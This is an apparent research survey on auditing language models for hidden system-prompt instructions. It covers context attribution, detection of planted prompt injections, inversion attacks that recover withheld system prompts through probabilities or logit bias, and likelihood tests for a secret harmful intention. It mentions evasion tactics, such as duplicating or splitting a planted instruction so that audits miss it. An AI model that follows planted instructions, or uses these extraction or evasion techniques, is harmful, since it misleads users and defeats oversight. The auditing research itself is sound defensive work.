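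To settle this for current models, researchers would need to measure how next-token distributions on the models' own answers change when older text is removed from prefixes of 100,000 tokens or more that include system prompts. They should report the largest shifts and where they occur, as well as the average. Planting an instruction with a known effect at several distances would test whether the method can detect it. Replacing the older text with unrelated text of the same length would separate the effect of its content from the effect of a shorter prefix.

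Comparing how well two models use distant text also requires comparing them with that text removed. In *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026), a new training method reduced the average loss on key tokens by 0.024 in one collection of texts with 32,000-token contexts. With the distant text removed, the method still reduced the loss by 0.009, so only 0.015 of the reduction came from using that text better. On government reports, the same control was inconclusive.

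An auditor without token probabilities would have to sample answers from the full and shortened prefixes and count how many recommend coffee. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 42 answers from each prefix. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% under the same conditions requires about 1,500 from each.

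## Whether removing a passage shows that the model used it

Masking all the older text shows whether a step depends on something far back, but not on which passage. To find the passage, researchers use context attribution, in which they divide the context into sources, usually sentences or paragraphs, and score each one by how the output changes without it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support it. If the drinks assistant misreads a sentence in the catalogue, its answer depends on that sentence even though the sentence doesn't support the answer.

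### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest score is leave-one-out. The auditor deletes one source s from the context C and rescores the response R that the model already gave to the question Q:

score(s) = log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s)

For the response "coffee" and the sponsor's line, the score is ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56. Because the response stays fixed, the score measures a direct effect and excludes any influence that passes through the model's earlier words. The auditor needs n + 1 runs of the model to score n sources.

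Leave-one-out fails when two passages in the context support the same answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of a television series. One passage states the date, and another is a planted instruction to output the same date. Deleting either passage barely changes the answer, because the other remains.

Suppose either of two passages alone raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and both together also give 0.9. Leave-one-out scoring, measured here as the drop in probability when one passage is deleted, gives each passage 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though deleting both would lower the probability to 0.2. A sponsor could therefore keep a leave-one-out audit from detecting its instruction's influence by writing the instruction twice.

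Leave-one-out can also understate contributions that depend on several parts working together, even when no part is redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which three cooperating agents had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles duplicates differently. Let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the context contains only the sources in S. The Shapley value of s is the average of

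v(S with s added) − v(S)

over every order in which one could add the sources, where S is the set already present when s arrives. Two passages have only two orders. The passage that comes first raises the probability by 0.7, and the one that comes second adds nothing, so each receives (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. The two values add up to 0.7, the whole effect of the context.

The same 0.35 can arise in very different situations:

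| | Neither | One alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The effects add up | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both are necessary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one passage and keeping everything else. In the first row, deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct. The Shapley value divides the total effect among the passages so that identical passages get equal credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a deletion. In the first row, each passage has a Shapley value of 0.35, but deleting one lowers the probability by 0 if the other is present and by 0.7 if it is absent.

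Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think duplicates should get no credit. They worry that an auditor who sees credit spread over several copies will think several independent sources agreed. They score each passage by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides, so two exact duplicates both get zero. They also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the original passages' scores unchanged. These two results conflict, because a single instruction that affects the output has a positive score, which drops to zero when a copy of it is added.

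### Fitting a model to random deletions

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the sources, which is more than a million runs for 20 sentences. ContextCite needs far fewer. It has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the sources by keeping or deleting each one with probability one half.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original response.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
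4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the response from which sources were present. The weights are the attribution scores.

Write vⱼ = 1 if source j is present and vⱼ = 0 if it is not. The fitted model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

For a long response, p is tiny, so the log odds nearly equal the log probability. The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the data because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sources usually matter for any one statement. When only a few sources matter, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out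 would need 99.

Attribution still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and the auditor can reuse them for every statement in the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The coffee sponsor, with a factor of 1.75, would not have counted.

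They also suspect that the linear model fails when many sources contain the same information. If any one of five passages is enough to support the response, the response becomes less likely only when all five are missing, which happens in one of every 32 random subsets on average. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that no run leaves out all five, in which case the probability stays the same across runs and the regression has no variation to fit.

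All these methods measure what a passage adds to some set of other passages, but they consider different sets. The table applies them to the case where any one copy raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. It uses probabilities throughout and leaves out ContextCite's sparsity penalty.

| Score | What the passage is added to | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All the other passages | 0 | 0 |
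| Linear fit, as in ContextCite | A random half of the others | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | Sets of every size, with equal weight for each size | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Single passage | Nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A regression like ContextCite's can also estimate Shapley values if it gives more weight to runs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sources, a method known as Kernel SHAP. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that uniform weighting was better than Kernel SHAP at identifying the sources whose deletion lowered the response's probability most.

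### Faster searches and other substitutes

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) speed up leave-one-out scoring rather than replace it. They reuse the cached keys and values for the text before each deletion, which in theory saves about half the computation. They delete whole paragraphs first and examine individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. They also use a small model in place of a large one to score the large model's response. Scores from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.88 and 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Together, these techniques can make attribution more than 300 times faster.

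AttriBoT aims to match leave-one-out's scores, so it also gives duplicated passages a score of zero. Its small stand-in model can also mislead an audit. If extra training has made the large model unusually responsive to a certain brand name, a small model without that training won't respond to it, and the score will miss the dependence.

TracLLM searches for the K passages that contribute most. It divides the context into at most 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the best K, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. The number of runs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. The groups' scores can be Shapley values, except that Wang and colleagues average only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a passage may add little until another one is present. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" does not help to compare Alice with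 Charlie until the context also includes "Bob is taller than Charlie".

When a passage appears twice, half of each copy's contributions are 0.7 and half are zero, so averaging only the top fifth gives each copy a score of 0.7 instead of 0.35. TracLLM thus gives both copies full credit, and its scores no longer add up to the total effect. Wang and colleagues prove that, for large enough K, their search finds every responsible passage if the model produces the output exactly when at least one of them is present, or exactly when all of them are. The proof does not cover an instruction that only makes "coffee" more likely.

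*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores context tokens by their contribution to a vote among stored entries, rather than to the model's own output. Each entry pairs a context token with the network's internal activations for the text before it. To explain a word in the response, the method looks up the most similar entries and lets them vote on the next word. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, so the method doesn't need sampling. The paper reports accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods at tracing individual words, such as names and numbers.

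But these Shapley values are for the vote, not for the model's own probabilities. A context token can receive positive credit for "coffee" only if it is the token "coffee". If the sponsor had written "steer customers away from tea", no word of that instruction could receive positive credit for the recommendation.

None of these shortcuts comes with a general guarantee of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating leave-one-out scores that does. They prove that a number of model evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε is enough to estimate every score to within ε, however long the context is. The guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly as one gradually reduces each token's influence, and the method requires derivatives from inside the network. So far they have tested it on a small retrieval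 task with Llama-3.2-1B.

### When the model already knows

A fact in the context may also be stored in the model's weights. Suppose a passage states the right answer, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.9 whether or not the passage is in the context. Leave-one-out gives the passage a score of zero, as it would if the context contained a duplicate. But here the Shapley value is also zero, because deleting text from the context doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A low score could therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned what it says.

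Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what a model had learned. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, they built a context of six passages, three from a collection of documents they would later use for fine-tuning and three from a collection they would hold out. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, and the researchers shuffled the six selected passages and had GPT-4o smooth them into one document. They called the resulting dataset WMDP-Cyber++. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B before and after fine-tuning each model on the first collection.

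The rankings from before and after fine-tuning had a rank-biased overlap of 0.34 to 0.56. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to the top places. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the AttriBoT and TracLLM rankings on Qwen3-8B, at 0.34, agreed hardly more than random ones would. ContextCite and TracLLM also sample at random, so two runs on the same model would already disagree to some extent. Without a comparison between such runs, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

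Trinh and colleagues regard these changes as a failure, because a passage supports the answer just as well after the model has learned the same fact. That follows if a score should measure what a passage says, but a lower score after fine-tuning may well be correct if it should measure whether the output depends on the passage. Scores from the three methods based on output probabilities shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's, which come from internal activations, changed only slightly.

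The second test checked whether the scores could reveal which of the two collections a passage came from. Guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, and the other results were also close to 0.5.

This test is particularly hard because Trinh and colleagues kept only the questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any context but the original model did not. The fine-tuned model can answer those questions without any of the six passages, so deleting one may make little difference whichever collection it came from. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the rule for turning scores into labels also attributed every passage with a below-average score to the model's weights, including any that were simply unhelpful. The result is good evidence that a deletion score can't identify where the model's knowledge came from, but weaker evidence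 that the scores misstate the effect of deletion.

### What to put in the gap

Removing a passage may leave a context unlike any the model would receive in use, and the output may change for that reason alone. Removal can also change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie, so the score for that sentence includes the effect of changing what the last sentence means.

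Random deletion makes the problem worse. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences at a time, so its scores describe the model's behaviour on heavily damaged documents. Leave-one-out stays closer to the original text because it removes only one passage, but any duplicate of that passage remains, so the score can miss the model's dependence on their shared content. Even deleting one passage could damage the text in WMDP-Cyber++, where GPT-4o had added transitional phrases to join the passages. The next passage could then begin by referring to something that had been deleted.

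An auditor can avoid the gap in several ways, each of which changes the comparison:

- A placeholder, such as a row of dots, shows the model that something is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to deletion.
- A mask on the network's attention keeps every other token in place but requires access to the network. Liaw and colleagues use a gradual version and note that researchers haven't agreed on how to reduce a token's influence by degrees.
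- A neutral sentence of the same length keeps the text natural. However, someone has to decide what counts as neutral.
- An opposite instruction, such as one to promote tea, tests whether the model follows whatever the passage says.

Dependence is always measured relative to a stated alternative, so these options give different numbers without contradicting one another. For the sponsor's line, the most useful comparison is probably the prompt the operator would have used without a sponsor. If several neutral replacements give similar scores, damage to the text probably doesn't explain the result.

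### A formal limit on attribution scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, the scores from any such method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

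Shapley values are complete and linear, and the three cases with two passages show how they can mislead. Each passage gets a Shapley value of 0.35 in all three cases, so an auditor who sees only those scores can't tell whether deleting one passage will lower the probability by 0, 0.35 or 0.7. Leave-one-out is not complete, since its scores add up to 0 in the first case and 1.4 in the third, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem also establishes only that complete and linear methods can fail, not how often they fail on real prompts.

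Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method. Testing two suspicious passages takes four runs: with neither passage, only the first, only the second, and both. The auditor can then report all four probabilities without choosing a score. Testing ten passages this way takes 1,024 runs, so the auditor still needs a way to narrow down a long list.

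### Measuring the quality of a score

Researchers have mostly evaluated attribution scores by making more deletions. One common measure, the top-k log-probability drop, is how much the response's log probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are deleted. Another, the linear datamodeling score, uses random deletions. The summed scores of the sources that remain after each deletion serve as a prediction, and the measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the response's actual probabilities.

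Trinh and colleagues point out that both measures favour methods that resemble them. ContextCite fits a linear model to random deletions, and its linear datamodeling scores on three datasets with LLaMA3-8B were 0.87 to 0.97, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, is by definition the best possible method for the top-1 drop. Yet on questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite's top-1 drop with LLaMA3-8B was 64.2 and AttriBoT's was 38.9, so either AttriBoT's approximation must have been much less accurate than exact leave-one-out there, or the two methods weren't tested in the same way. With Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT's drop was larger, at 99.8 compared with 61.7 for ContextCite.

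Duplicates also distort these measures. In the two-passage case, a method that ranks the two responsible passages first and second gets a top-1 drop of zero, because the model can still get the answer from the other copy. Its top-2 drop is ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50.

Trinh and colleagues propose measuring correct answers instead of probabilities. They compare accuracy with the full context, with no context, with only the top k passages, and with everything except those passages. This tests separately whether the passages are sufficient and whether they are necessary. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages alone produced the full accuracy gain from the context, but deleting them removed only 44% of that gain. The remaining passages evidently supplied much of the same information, so the kind of redundancy in the worked example also occurs in realistic contexts.

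### How well the scores find planted passages

Defenders of attribution can reply that an auditor needs a short list of passages to read, and that a score can provide one even if it doesn't accurately measure how much each passage matters. Researchers test this by planting a passage that changes the answer and checking whether the method finds it.

In their first test, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, which they split into 100-word passages. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. In a second test, they added five false texts per question to a database from which the model received 50 texts. The table gives each method's precision as a range over three datasets. Precision is the share of the passages a method named that were planted. The times are for the first test.

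| Method | Repeated instruction | False texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 182–464 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 | 2–3 |
| Shapley, by sampling | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 359–645 |
| Single passage | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4–5 |

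Leave-one-out does as badly as expected from the redundancy argument. More surprisingly, giving the model one passage at a time and recording the probability of the response (last row) works about as well as TracLLM on the repeated instruction, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. This works because each planted instruction is sufficient by itself. An attacker could defeat the method by splitting the instruction into two parts that do nothing alone. TracLLM is designed to handle that case, but the main tests did little to show whether it has an advantage there.

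ContextCite also does well when there is a single planted passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the planted text had the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on the small model Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 attacks optimised by computer against the same model, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. The paper's summary figure of more than 95% is consistent with pooling all three sets, so it mostly reflects the Llama-3-8B results.

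One of the misses is good evidence for the method. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, ContextCite gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence in the article about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text that seemed to have caused the refusal. The model still refused after the researchers removed the planted text, so ContextCite had found a cause they didn't expect.

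Another miss is more worrying for someone trying to detect a sponsor's influence. An instruction to mention "10-ball" in an answer about a pool player changed only a detail, and it scored in the top three but not first. Most of these attacks replace the whole answer. The coffee company's instruction leaves the answer looking normal, so success with cruder attacks doesn't show that the same methods would find it.

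### An experiment to compare the scores

The scores 0 and 0.35 are both correct calculations from the same four probabilities, so no experiment can show that either is the right score in general. An experiment could, however, show which one better predicts what an auditor wants to know.

Researchers could plant an instruction in realistic prompts as one copy, two copies, or two parts that work only together, and plant a harmless line of similar length in other prompts. For each prompt, they would measure the response's probability with every combination of the planted passages present or replaced, using several neutral replacements. Each attribution method would score the original prompt without access to those measurements. They would then check how well its scores predict the effect of removing one passage, the effect of removing all of them, and whether one passage alone is enough. Some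 of the planted instructions should shift a probability by no more than 0.3, for example from 0.4 to 0.7.

To include knowledge in the weights, the experiment needs two versions of the model. One would learn the planted fact in training, and the other would train on the same amount of unrelated text. Training then replaces the second passage as a source of the fact, and running both models with and without the remaining passage gives four probabilities. If the probability were 0.2 with neither source and 0.9 with either one or both, this would show that either source is enough, which no deletion from a single model's context can show.

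If a prompt contains "recommend coffee" twice and either copy is enough to produce the output, removing text does not establish which copy the network relied on in the original run. To find out, researchers would have to intervene inside the network. They could keep the text the same and replace the activations at one copy with those from a line recommending tea. If the output changed when they did this to the first copy but not to the second, that would be evidence that the network relied on the first, even though leave-one-out gives both copies a score of zero.

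## Whether hidden instructions can be recovered from output probabilities

If the operator of the drinks assistant withholds its system prompt, an auditor can't delete the coffee company's line and see what changes. The auditor can instead try to reconstruct the prompt from the model's outputs, or write down guesses at it and check which guess makes the outputs most probable.

### Reading a prompt out of one distribution

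Language model inversion is the recovery of a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Morris, Zhao and colleagues were the first to do this from the next-token distribution, in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). To test whether the distribution holds enough information, they replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the distributions later in the text. The KL divergence could fall to almost zero, yet many bits of the stored probabilities still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, and much of the remaining difference was in tokens that the model would almost never write. A distribution can therefore carry traces of prompt words that have practically no effect on the answer.

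Morris and colleagues trained a second model, the inverter, to read those traces. Llama-2 7B's output distribution consists of 32,000 probabilities. They took the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces and fed the pieces to T5, a small pretrained language model, as if each piece were a word. T5 then generated a guess at the prompt. They trained it on about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the distribution that followed it.

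The inverter recovered 27% of held-out prompts word for word from the base version of Llama-2 7B and 23% from the chat version. An inverter trained on sampled text instead of probabilities recovered no prompts exactly, and neither did any of 20 requests designed to make the chat version reveal its prompt. On prompts unlike those in training, the recovery rate for the chat version fell to 8% for coding tasks and 7% for a collection of conversations about helpful and harmful requests.

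The inverter reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, with the correct publication year for Salinger's book. Because an inverter fills gaps with plausible text, in an audit it could name the wrong coffee company or produce an ordinary shop assistant's prompt that mentions no sponsor.

Few services return the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens, but some let users add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. With the temperature at zero, the auditor can raise the bias on "coffee" until the model outputs it instead of "tea". The smallest bias needed equals the gap between the two logits, which is 0.405 in the drinks example without a sponsor. A binary search finds this gap to ten binary digits in about ten queries, so covering the whole vocabulary takes around 320,000 queries. A provider can block this method by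 removing the logit bias setting. Top-k and top-p also protect the prompt, because they discard improbable tokens and the inverter needed almost the entire distribution to work well.

### More steps for the same number of queries

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a much cheaper way to collect the same information. Their method is called PILS, for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences". It relies on how a language model produces its logits. The last layer outputs a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. Each token i has its own fixed list of D weights, wᵢ, and its logit is the product wᵢ · h. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every log probability, so that amount cancels when one token is compared with another:

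log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each comparison gives one linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h. If D of these equations are independent, they determine h, and h determines the probabilities of all the other tokens. An auditor who doesn't know the weights still obtains h up to a fixed linear transformation, and the inverter can learn to work with the transformed version. The compression loses nothing, apart from rounding. (This is an exact consequence of the network's last layer, whereas the low rank of logit tables across prompts is approximate and comes from training.)

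A full distribution for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, has 100,277 probabilities, but Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 are enough. An auditor could therefore cover 21 steps with fewer probabilities than one full distribution contains. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

| Inverter | Prompts like those in training | Coding tasks | Helpful and harmful requests |
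|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS, one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Earlier inverter that reads only text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |

PILS has no advantage when it uses only one step, as expected if the compression only saves queries. The gains come from the extra steps, because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable once the model had written "fear". Similarly, the coffee company's instruction might have little effect on the probabilities until the assistant gets to the choice of drink.

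The inverter has to be trained on the model under audit, or one very close to it. Nazir and colleagues scored inverters from 0 to 100 on the token overlap between the true and recovered prompts. An inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 84 on that model but 47 on the 13-billion-parameter version. It scored 38 on Mistral, a model from another developer, where the text-only inverter scored 61. An outside auditor would therefore need to collect the audited model's responses to very many known prompts before trying to recover an unknown one.

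### Recovering system prompts

The coffee company's line would be in a system prompt, and PILS recovers system prompts much less accurately than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues measured recovery with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 100. PILS scored 79 on ordinary prompts like those in its training data, but 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples raised the 11 to 16. The researchers suspect that chat models have learned not to reveal system prompts. Length probably contributes too, since system prompts often combine a role, a tone and several rules.

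In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) did better on a different collection, using eight text answers per prompt and no probabilities. Their method needs the model's weights because it uses the model itself to generate the recovered prompt. It reached a BLEU score of 24 but recovered only 2 of 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%). GPT-4o scored the recovered prompts 94 out of 100, so most of them evidently captured the gist. That might be enough for a competitor who wants to copy the assistant, but it is less useful to an auditor, because a reconstruction can get the assistant's role and tone right and still omit a single sentence, such as one about coffee.

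More recent work needs less access, but mostly deals with short prompts. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains an inverter to predict each previous token, so that it can work backwards from a single response to the prompt. On 100 prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens given to a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the paper reports an exact-match score of 65% and a token-overlap score of 64%. Under the usual definitions, the overlap score can't be the lower of the two, because every prompt recovered word for word would score 100% for overlap. The exact-match score must therefore measure something looser. With Llama 2 7B, the exact-match score was 17%.

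Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token inputs exactly in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, but they started from GPT-2's last-layer activations, which services don't normally return.

An auditor who can run the same model can check a reconstructed prompt by testing whether it reproduces the observed outputs, but a match doesn't always identify the original. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to the answer 2, so no method can recover from that answer which one the user typed.

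### An owl in a list of numbers

Inversion works best when a model echoes its instructions. But an instruction can also leave traces in text that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in work on "subliminal learning", published in *Nature* in 2026. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, describes the procedure:

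1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt which tells it that it loves owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Train a second model, the student, on the resulting sequences without the system prompt.

A student model trained only on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love owls comes to favor owls too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect weak or absent when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also found that a language model could not tell the sequences of two differently instructed teachers apart to any useful degree. According to Amram, later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few tokens that differently instructed teachers would predict differently.

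The owl instruction must therefore change the probabilities of some digits. Few auditors would think to look for this dependence, and it suggests that a sponsor's instruction might also affect answers that never mention a drink.

### Scoring answers under two descriptions

Amram, an independent researcher, tested in October 2026 whether such traces can identify a hidden prompt without training a student. The test is called persona-header likelihood evaluation (PHLE). It uses a base model, which has learned to predict ordinary text but has had no further training as an assistant. The auditor writes a short description of the assistant for each of two hypotheses, such as "The assistant loves owls" and "The assistant loves trains". They put each description at the top of a transcript, add the question that the audited model received, and have the base model score the audited model's answer x:

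Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, question) − log P(x | description B, question)

A positive value favours A. The auditor then adds up the values from many answers. All the probabilities come from a base model that the auditor runs, so the audited service only needs to supply text.

The reason for using a base model is the persona selection model, a theory proposed by researchers at Anthropic. According to this theory, base models learn to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If so, a base model may already be able to predict, to some extent, how an assistant with a secret love of owls would write.

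### Why evidence adds up across answers

If the answers are independent, the probability of a whole set is the product of their separate probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratios add. The drinks auditor gains 0.19 nats per answer on average and therefore needs about 16 answers to reach 3.0 nats, which corresponds to odds of twenty to one.

Individual answers are noisy, but the total score over k answers grows in proportion to k, while its random spread grows only as √k. Amram measures the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen set of answers from the first source scores higher than one from the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For the drinks assistant with and without a sponsor, the AUC is 0.65 with one answer and about 0.99 with 30.

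Adding the ratios this way requires each answer to come from a separate conversation. Within one conversation, later answers depend on earlier ones, so the auditor would have to include the earlier answers in the prefix. Amram tried that, and it worked less well than scoring each answer alone.

The best possible score uses the model that actually wrote the answers, with the two real system prompts in place of the descriptions. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, no test with the same rate of false alarms can detect more true cases than one based on the true likelihood ratio. An auditor who knows that the probability of tea is 0.6 without the sponsor and 0.3 with it can't do better by studying the same answers in some other way. (In Amram's experiment the ceiling is slightly approximate, because the probabilities don't account for the removal of some answers before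 scoring.)

Even this best possible test can't detect an instruction whose trigger appears in none of the questions.

### What the likelihood test found

Amram generated answers with the 7-billion-parameter assistant version of Olmo 3, an open model, and scored them with its base version. The questions were either number sequences to continue or 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. In the most safety-relevant case, the system prompt began "You have a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user", followed by a statement that the model had no opportunity to do this and should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. Amram removed answers that contained suspicious words or that Olmo rated as harmful or unusual.

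For the last two columns, Amram gave a model both candidate system prompts and asked which one had produced each answer, again adding up the scores over 30 answers.

| Comparison | PHLE, 1 answer | PHLE, 30 answers | Olmo asked directly | GPT-4.1 asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
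| Secret harm or no prompt, dilemmas | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The likelihood test also distinguished a secret desire to harm the user from one to become the user's closest friend, with an AUC of 0.88 from 30 answers, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1.

These gains are about as large as we would expect if each answer provided independent evidence. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.62 for one answer implies about 0.95 for 30 answers combined, and 0.54 implies about 0.71. By the same calculation, distinguishing the owl prompt from no prompt with an AUC of 0.95 would take very roughly 270 number sequences.

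With the real system prompts, the generating model separated secret harm from no prompt with an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer, which is the ceiling. A base model that scores each answer with a paraphrased description loses most of the evidence in it.

PHLE detected the secret-harm instruction even though the instruction had no visible effect on the model's behaviour. When Amram gave the model easy opportunities to do harm, 5.8% of its answers were harmful, the same as without the instruction.

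The comparison may understate how well direct questioning works. An AUC of 0.02 means almost perfect separation in the wrong direction, so Olmo's answers about the owl sequences did contain information, but an auditor would need labelled examples to know that the scores should be reversed. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger current model might do better. An earlier version of the paper used owls against eagles as its main example. After Amram corrected the direct questions to present the candidates in both orders, they worked about as well as PHLE on that example, and the paper now leads with owls against trains.

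An AUC of 0.94 also doesn't mean the test is right 94% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary assistants would catch about 71% of those with the secret instruction. At that threshold, if one assistant in 100 had such an instruction, only about one in eight flagged assistants would have one.

The results held up in a second family of models. With Qwen2.5 as both the generator and the base model, the AUC for secret harm against no prompt rounded to 1.00 using 30 answers. Base models also worked on text from the other family. Qwen's base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers, while Qwen's assistant version scored 0.61 even though it had the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while training as an assistant differs more between developers. An auditor might therefore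 be able to use a base model from another family when a commercial model's own base version isn't public.

### Where the likelihood test fails

On number sequences, PHLE could not separate the secret wish to harm from the secret wish for friendship (AUC 0.52). PHLE also depends partly on the words an instruction brings into the answers. When Amram told the owl and eagle versions not to mention their animals, the AUC on dilemmas fell to 0.56. Weaker instructions were also harder to detect. When system prompts said only that owls or trains were the model's favourite or fascinated it, the AUC for distinguishing owls from trains was between 0.59 and 0.77.

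Vague hypotheses are a more basic problem. Amram tried the description "The assistant has a hidden intention", adding that the assistant had no opportunity to act on it. This separated secret-harm answers from answers without a system prompt as well as the specific description did, with a score of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-loving answers perfectly, although that model had been told to show its love of owls openly. The vague description mostly detected the presence of a system prompt, which nearly every commercial assistant has.

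The raw scores also greatly overstate the evidence. A total of 10 nats nominally means odds of 22,000 to one, but when secret harm is compared with no prompt, Amram's fitted correction for totals over 30 answers reduces this to slightly less than even odds. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this kind of bias. If the drinks auditor assumes that an unsponsored assistant has a 0.6 probability of answering "tea", but the true figure is 0.4, each answer from such an assistant moves the total towards "sponsor" by 0.06 nats on average. After about 50 answers, the auditor would report odds of nearly twenty to one that the assistant has a sponsor.

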